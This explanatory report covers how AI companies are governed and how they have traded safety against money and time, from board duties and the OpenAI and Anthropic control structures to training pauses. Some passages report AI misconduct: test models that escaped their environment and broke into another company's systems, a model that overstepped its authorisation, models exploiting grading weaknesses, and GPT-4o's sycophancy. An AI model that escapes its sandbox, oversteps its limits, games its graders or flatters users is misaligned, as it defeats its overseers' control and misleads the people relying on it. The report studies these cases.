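These cases did not make directors liable whenever a product does harm, and in August 2026 Boeing's directors won the dismissal of an oversight suit. Once a board has a safety committee, regular reports and minutes that record the discussion, a stockholder has to show that the directors knew of a specific warning and deliberately did nothing, and such proof is rare. The duty therefore mainly pushes boards to set up ways for bad news to reach them, and a board can satisfy it with a committee that hears reports but does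 little in response.

An AI company whose board never hears about harm from its chatbot would be taking a risk after *Marchand*, since answering questions is as central to its business as ice cream was to Blue Bell's. But the oversight duty mostly concerns violations of the law. Blue Bell was subject to food safety rules and Boeing to aviation rules. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on mortgages, the Court of Chancery refused to extend the duty to directors who had misjudged an ordinary business risk. No statute sets a maximum error rate for advice about headache tablets, so a board that tolerates a mediocre rate has probably made a business decision, however many people it affects. A new safety law would bind the company and also give its directors something they must monitor.

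### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose stated in the company's charter. Sections 362 and 365 of Delaware's corporation statute impose this duty. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

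The directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) may approve the $20 million for pharmacists because wrong answers hurt people, even if they expect the company to end up poorer. They therefore avoid the problem that Newmark and Buckmaster had. An angry investor would also find it much harder to sue them over safety spending.

The statute does very little for somebody who wants more safety spending. It sets no weights for the balance, so a board that considers users' interests and decides that profit matters more has still balanced them. Under section 365, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they were informed, had no personal stake, and made a decision that at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The section also rules out any duty to the people whom the company affects, so although the directors must weigh the interests of the man with high blood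 pressure, they don't owe him anything as a result.

He also cannot sue to enforce the balance. Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can bring such a suit. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%. OpenAI is still unlisted, and 2% of its shares are worth roughly $25 billion at its current valuation. Anthropic's threshold would have been about $30 billion, but its listing lowered that to $2 million, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83. A group of small investors who use Claude could now plausibly bring a suit, but they would have to do so as stockholders and persuade a court that no sensible person would have struck the balance as the board did.

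A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose, but the statute doesn't require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Directors may therefore be generous to users, but whether they are depends on who chooses them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given much of the power to choose directors to people who are supposed to put the mission first.

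### OpenAI: a charity appoints the board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that very capable AI benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit's directors controlled the arm, chose their own successors and owed their loyalty to the mission.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust. The directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, but they had no way to run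 a company whose employees were ready to walk out and whose partner, Microsoft, was ready to hire them. Many of those employees also held equity that would have been worth much less without him.

OpenAI spent much of 2025 negotiating a new structure with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is registered, and California, where it is based. They oversee charities on the public's behalf, and their consent mattered because OpenAI couldn't freely transfer a charity's assets to investors. In October 2025, both conditionally agreed not to oppose the change. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC) with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the sole power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors.

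On matters of safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This condition goes well beyond the statute. A director of an ordinary PBC could vote to release a risky model because the revenue outweighed the risk, but an OpenAI director who voted for that reason would break the company's commitments.

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend that board's meetings and receives the same information as its members.

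The arrangement may be weaker in practice than its terms suggest, because the two boards overlapped almost completely when it began. Every foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group, so to replace the company's directors, the foundation's board would have had to remove its own members from the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on both boards. The foundation also holds a stake in the company that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring, so the amount it can give away rises and falls with the company's profits.

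Much also depends on what counts as safety. A model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety problem, but an incomplete answer about ibuprofen or a lower default effort for free users is less obviously one. A company that treats these as questions of product quality can weigh them against revenue like anything else. The committee's strongest power, to halt a release, is poorly suited to such problems, since many changes in reliability come from system prompts and default settings that a company can alter without releasing a new model.

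Elon Musk, a co-founder who later started a competitor, sued over OpenAI's turn towards profit, but the verdict in May 2026 left the restructuring in place. Enforcement therefore rests mainly with the two attorneys general, who can bring a case if OpenAI breaks its commitments but can also agree to loosen them. Fortune (2026), reporting on Fried and Reiter's paper, relayed the prediction that OpenAI might ask them to loosen the commitments if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price.

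### Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and the employees

Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders could design its structure freely. In 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. The share sale of November 2026 added special rights for the founders. Trading began on November 19 (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). The sale has gone through, and the company expected to keep about $117 billion after fees from it and a concurrent private sale (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

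The S-1 describes five classes of common stock, which differ mainly in their voting rights. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives more detail on who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
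| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four, and the founders effectively decide the other three through their Class F share. Anthropic tells buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The one exception is when a majority of the seven founders can't agree, in which case the Class F share is voted in the same proportions as the public's shares.

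The founders' voting power is far larger than their financial stake. By Lichtenberg's account, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of the company. They would keep their 50.1% of the vote even if they gave away nearly all of those shares, and each has pledged to give away 80%. But each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so for now they have a great deal to gain from a higher share price. The main reason for having a trust is that the trustees don't have much to gain from one.

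The trust elects four of the seven directors, but its control over one of those seats is limited. That seat belongs to a "designated" director, according to a TechCrunch report summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). If the trust nominates someone for the seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of the employees. Without that seat, the trust and the founders each have three directors they can rely on. The founders are also represented on the committee. Nasdaq normally requires the committee's members to be independent directors, but it exempts companies that a single party controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven directors.

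Through this process, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz put it. That would require a dispute over the designated seat, a refusal by the committee and an employee vote against the trustees. After the events at OpenAI in 2023, a company would understandably want to know what its staff think before a small group replaces the leadership. But the process also means that people whose wealth is largely Anthropic stock may have the last word on the seat that decides the majority.

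Shortly before the offering, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and that the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. The vacancy left three directors on each side, so the trust's failure to fill it gave the deciding vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust is supposed to help oversee.

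Stockholders have had another way around the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who worked on the design, describes a mechanism that lets a supermajority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required majority growing over time. Anthropic calls it a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a kill switch. The exact percentages are not public. In the company's pre-offering charter, loops found no clause that would let stockholders override the trust. That charter required the trust's consent to turn its share into ordinary stock. The mechanism must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reached much the same conclusion about an older charter.

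If the failsafe survived the offering and follows the general vote, outside investors can no longer use it without the founders, since they hold at most 49.9% of the vote. That would protect the trust from impatient fund managers but leave it exposed to the seven founders, who already have the most influence over the company.

If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in the company that holds the founders' share, the share disappears. According to KSL, the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that nobody can replace all the directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date. The trust, which already elects most of the board, would be the strongest force in the company once the founders' share is gone.

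According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), which cites the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can only choose directors and give advice, so any effect they have on Claude's reliability is indirect. The four current trustees come from global health, central banking, national security and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. That may not be a disadvantage in dealing with everyday errors. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan comes from an industry that must collect reports of side effects, but nothing in the structure requires the committee to examine how often Claude is wrong about medicines.

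### Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX

The other large providers have no mission guardians. Their directors work under the ordinary rules, and the companies differ mainly in who elects the board.

At Alphabet, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each and together have about half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a clear majority at Meta. Such structures have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Other shareholders cannot vote out a controlling founder, who can therefore ignore a bad quarter. This makes it easier for the founder to spend money on reliability, but also easier to neglect it.

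In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued that Meta's directors harmed their own stockholders if they raised the company's profits at the expense of the wider economy, because most investors own shares in many companies. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit, holding that directors of an ordinary corporation must serve stockholders as owners of that particular company. Under this rule, the harm a chatbot does to the outside world counts only to the extent that it also harms the company that runs it.

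Microsoft is a Washington corporation with one vote per share and no controlling owner. Its investors could replace the board at an annual meeting, so it is probably the most exposed of these companies to what large investment funds want. SpaceX is a Texas corporation controlled by Elon Musk. It absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, and CBS News noted that it raised $75 billion when it went public in June. Texas lets listed companies bar anyone with less than 3% of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. xAI began as a PBC but gave up that status in 2024 without asking its users, and hardly anyone noticed until the following year.

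### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics of structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's usually argue that the guardians will do too little. The guardians depend on investors for money, on large technology companies for chips and on employees who own stock. Nobody can pay them for success, because there is no agreed measure of how much a company has benefited humanity. On this view, they eventually give way. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review* that calls this "amoral drift" and describes it as possibly inevitable.

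Fried and Reiter, both of Harvard, accept that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because guardians answer to nobody, they can take drastic steps that both hurt investors and defeat the guardians' own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to let a board of independent directors, who chose their own successors, protect the brand's social mission. The arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. Then in July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner.

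Several American states sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor moved in, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, so Ben & Jerry's directors, who had wanted to end those sales, had made them harder to stop.

Fried and Reiter see Altman's dismissal as following the same pattern. The directors put the company at risk of collapse, apparently at least partly out of concern for safety. Altman then regained his job and board seat, all but one of the original directors left, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to found possible competitors. They see Anthropic's kill switch as a sensible response. Investors have less to fear from guardians they can dismiss, but such guardians are also more likely to do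 too little.

The argument rests on very few cases. By Fried and Reiter's own count, only three companies have ever had guardians with a mission sharply opposed to investors' interests. Patagonia and Bosch have mission owners but no outside investors, and at Hershey and Novo Nordisk the mission and the profits largely coincide. Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Even the OpenAI episode could show either that the directors had too much power or that they had much less than their charter promised. They took drastic action on the Friday and had found by the following Tuesday that they couldn't enforce it. They also explained themselves very badly, and might have kept more support if they had given staff and investors specific reasons.

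Both dangers concern dramatic decisions, such as stopping a model or dismissing a chief executive. The reliability of ordinary answers rarely requires decisions like these, and here "too little" seems the more likely failure. No guardian would risk the company over a 1-percentage-point rise in wrong answers to free users. Neither structure requires guardians to ask for error rates at every meeting, though doing so would take almost no effort and frighten no investors.

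Fried and Reiter add that guardians at one or two companies won't do society much good, because companies without them will rush to take the profitable opportunities the others turn down. This argument is persuasive when a company declines to sell a dangerous product. It also applies to reliability for free users, who mostly can't check the answers, but much less for business customers, who run tests.

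## What have companies done when safety cost them money or time?

Company law gives directors so much freedom that we can't use it to predict how they will treat safety. Their past decisions are a better guide, especially those in which the safer choice reduced revenue or caused delay. For each decision, it helps to ask how much money or time the company gave up, who made the decision, whether it lasted and what else could explain it. The public record probably makes companies look more careful than they are, because they announce their own restraint and rarely mention requests for delay that they rejected.

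### OpenAI's safety committee

In May 2026 Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other releases, and that nobody had objected. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and policy advocates who criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and counts it as evidence that OpenAI is keeping its promise to let the committee halt releases.

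Sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press release. But outsiders don't know when or why the committee asked for these delays, so we can't tell whether they set OpenAI back two days or two months. The lack of pushback is hard to interpret too. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for things they could easily give.

Stepping in at release can also be too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models crashed a server on July 4, staff patched it, then resumed testing on July 7. Employees made these decisions about unreleased models within days. It is not public whether anyone told the committee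 at the time, though OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee the investigation.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined as directors in July, sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, and run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI about the committee in a list of questions in September. The committee can probably stop a launch, but it depends on managers to tell it about earlier problems.

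### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

After the July incident, OpenAI slowed some of its training. Its August 18 statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, for the latest models the company planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company's second reason for the slowdown was that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills, the highest in its risk framework.

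OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but didn't give a dollar figure. It estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, such as a test. A spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass this cost on to customers directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, so the company is absorbing it for now.

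The pause was short. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI restarted its largest run on August 28. One of the new rules, which may matter more in the long term, requires staff to pause the run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's second pause, which covered both training and evaluation, lasted from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the controls that followed. During the pause, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks,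 which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont attributes the decision to concerns voiced by the company's own researchers. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited a matter of weeks.

Politics could explain some of this. OpenAI announced the decision on the eve of a White House meeting with AI executives, when technology companies were under pressure over misuse of their models. A shortage of chips could also be part of the explanation. Earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan because Astra was straining its capacity (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company short of chips loses less by pausing training, because it can use some of them to serve customers. But there is no direct evidence that the shortage influenced OpenAI,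 and it doesn't explain why the company shelved the model it had already paid to train.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

### Restraint at Anthropic and Moonshot

In August, Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). However, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in the spring because the model could quickly find and exploit security flaws.

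On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which postpones sales more directly than delaying pretraining does. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety work.

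Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because only one training run starts later, while Anthropic's other research continues. The estimate also doesn't measure improvements in security and alignment, which were the main reason Anthropic wanted the time.

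Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company keeps doing it. He estimates that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026) is much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he calculates that the waits would gain 84 days over six more generations of models. He also objects that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days but won't adopt one unless his rivals do.

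Nobody knows yet whether the delay will last. Amodei has promised to extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages anyway. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have employee-like access at Anthropic and might be able to find out.

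Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that such evaluators can achieve much. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but those supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf also said in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The announcement came eleven days after trading began.

Investors did not treat the delay as a loss, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. The rise does not establish that the market rewards safety, because the price of these newly listed shares was swinging widely. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. They had recovered to about $92 before the essay appeared.

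Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, gave up some of its model's hacking ability for safety. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That is still far above the 33% its predecessor scored. Moonshot later published the weights, so people can run the model elsewhere and avoid any filters on Moonshot's servers. Those copies keep the change made in training, although someone with enough skill could probably train the missing knowledge back in. The change may not have cost Moonshot much revenue, since few people choose a chatbot for its hacking skills.

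### Compressed tests and weaker promises

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had planned the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The tests took place and no catastrophe followed, but when managers set a launch date before seeing the results, testers have little time to investigate anything worrying.

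A company can also make safety cheaper by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European rules, alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain lists several commitments that are missing from the new document or weaker in it:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
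| A model reaches the critical level | OpenAI stops further development | No such commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| The company's Safety Advisory Group | Decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough | No such role |
| Models that only OpenAI's staff use | Framework applies | Framework applies in some cases |

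OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. The advocates think the newer framework casts serious doubt on that. A less suspicious explanation is that OpenAI's lawyers kept the promises in the newer framework few because California can penalise the company for breaking it. Even so, the promise that could cost OpenAI the most, to stop developing a model, appears only in the Preparedness Framework, which does not carry that penalty.

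Astra was an early test of OpenAI's older framework. OpenAI paused some training and evaluation when the model approached the critical level. But Not For Private Gain complained that the company then restarted its largest run and prepared to release Astra without first writing down which safeguards a critical model needs. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it had said it would review it at least once a year. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule that developers must produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described fully rigorous safety cases as something to work towards.

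Anthropic went further than OpenAI by withdrawing a commitment not to train or release more capable models unless it had safeguards to match. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and some of the most demanding measures are now only recommendations to the industry. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. The company did take on some new duties, such as publishing regular risk reports.

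In his explanation, Kaplan more or less concedes that competition drove the change. The previous version of the policy required the board to approve amendments in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the trustees presumably had a chance to object. Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, as its defenders can point out. But outsiders can't hold a company to a delay it never promised, and the company can drop a voluntary delay more quietly than a published commitment.

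### Does caution hand customers to rivals?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in game theory where each side does better by going ahead, although both would do better if both held back.

Take two equal companies and some invented figures. A company that delays a model alone loses $800 million of business to its rival but wins $400 million from customers who value caution. Each delay also makes a serious accident less likely. That is worth $150 million to each company, since an accident at either would hurt both. If both delay, no customers move. The company's gain or loss is then:

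| | Rival delays | Rival goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company delays | +$300 million | −$250 million |
| Company goes ahead | +$550 million | $0 |

Whatever the rival does, the company is $250 million better off going ahead. The rival faces the same figures, so both go ahead and gain nothing, though each would have gained $300 million if both had waited. A law that binds both companies would solve the problem. So would a reputation for safety if it brought in more than $650 million of business instead of $400 million, because a company would then be better off delaying even if it did so alone.

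Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued on the same day as Amodei's essay that a company that holds back on its own can fall behind its rivals. This is hard to test against sales. OpenAI's annualized revenue was flat in the two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but too much else changed in that time, including its rivals' models, to attribute this to the delay.

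The companies have also built this argument into their policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post made a moral case for staying in the race. If a company thinks things will go well 80% of the time when it leads but only 60% of the time when someone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. The reasoning is sound if the percentages are right, but any company can persuade itself that it is more careful than its rivals.

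Amodei answers the competitive argument with what he calls a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract people and rivals copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the company almost always becomes much more interested in that practice. He has only sometimes seen a similar effect among customers. Amodei has a stake in this claim, and his evidence is mostly about hiring. Researchers choosing an employer are unusually well informed about safety, unlike most customers. Someone could use a chatbot for years without learning whether its developer had been running a serious risk. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would also fall on people who had never been customers.

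Mowshowitz found that when Anthropic was looking for investors, its S-1 played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In a later essay, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't, which seems true of OpenAI as well.

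As with accuracy, a reputation for safety probably helps sales most when customers can see faults. If a business lets a model act in its systems and the model goes beyond its instructions, the business may well notice and cancel the contract. GPT-6.1 Astra had a fault of roughly this kind, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it as well as an ethical one.

### Catastrophes and everyday errors

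Most of this restraint was meant to prevent rare but severe harm, such as a model breaking into other companies' computers or a thief stealing its weights. A company can get much better at preventing such harm without making its chatbot any less likely to give a man with high blood pressure the wrong answer about ibuprofen. OpenAI's new monitoring is designed to detect unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so it would not flag an incomplete answer about ibuprofen. A longer test period in 2024 would not necessarily have caught the problems users later complained about in GPT-4o, its flattery and their emotional dependence on it, because the compressed tests were designed to find other dangers.

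The two kinds of safety can compete for the same people. Some of the staff Anthropic moved had worked on inference, or running trained models, for instance to answer customers. The bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 were in that part of the system, so if the company moved too many of these engineers, it might take longer to find the next such bug. The delay doesn't affect Anthropic's current products, as Rojas notes, but users will wait longer for a new model that would probably have made fewer mistakes.

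Some of the spending improves both safety and reliability. In its August statement, OpenAI said it was training models to be more honest about their actions, capabilities and limitations, and to stop exploiting weaknesses in its grading. A model that reports that it never opened a drug leaflet is safer for a company using it as an agent and more reliable for a man asking about his headache.

In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said of his committee's work, "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here." The article gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of something the committee could stop. But OpenAI has not publicly described how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain, so outsiders can't tell whether a rise in wrong answers about medicines would reach the committee.

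## Why do chatbots flatter users and guess when they are unsure?

A chatbot's answers depend far more on which answers scored well during its training than on a board or safety committee, which sees few of the wrong ones. Some bad answers score better than they should. People like hearing that they are right, so a company that trains a model for approval can end up with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Most tests of AI models give no credit for "I don't know", so training for test scores can lead to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

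### How approval becomes a target

For preference training, a company usually has people pick the better of two answers and trains a second program, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and in the most common method the company fits the scores so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

The company then trains the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

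Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to the man with high blood pressure who asks if he can take ibuprofen. Answer A is "yes, that's fine" and answer B is "it depends on which tablets you take". Few of the raters know anything about drug interactions, and 60 of the 100 prefer A. By the formula, A scores about 0.4 higher than B.

Training can turn this mild preference into a very strong habit. Companies usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version. If β is the strength of that penalty, training that works perfectly gives

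new odds of A = old odds of A × e^((r_A − r_B) / β).

With β = 0.1, a model that used to give each answer half the time will give the plain yes 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred the other answer.

Raters mark down answers they can see are wrong, so preference training often makes a model more accurate. But their approval is a poor guide to accuracy when they can't check an answer, or when the accurate answer is unwelcome. Pharmacists would have judged the ibuprofen answers more accurately, but they cost more to hire than ordinary raters. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons cost almost nothing and collect ratings from millions of people. Most of those people presumably press a button soon after reading, before they can find out whether the advice was good.

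A chatbot can learn to flatter users even if nobody intends it to. A university laboratory that trained a model on the same ratings would see the same habits in it. Commercial motives have more influence on what a company does next, such as which ratings it adds, how much weight it gives them, and whether it removes flattery that users enjoy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

By early 2025, the rate at which users returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was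 controversial at the time because some colleagues couldn't see why it mattered whether people used ChatGPT.

For the April update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compared these versions on groups of users. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

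OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

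Invented figures show how adding a modest thumbs signal can favor flattery. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.6 points and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer wins if the thumbs signal has less than half the weight of the main one. Above that, the flattering answer wins, even while the main signal still counts for more.

Before a launch, OpenAI's staff also spend time talking to the new model, in what they call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during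 hands-on testing. If staff did identify the sycophancy before the release, OpenAI can't easily claim to have missed it.

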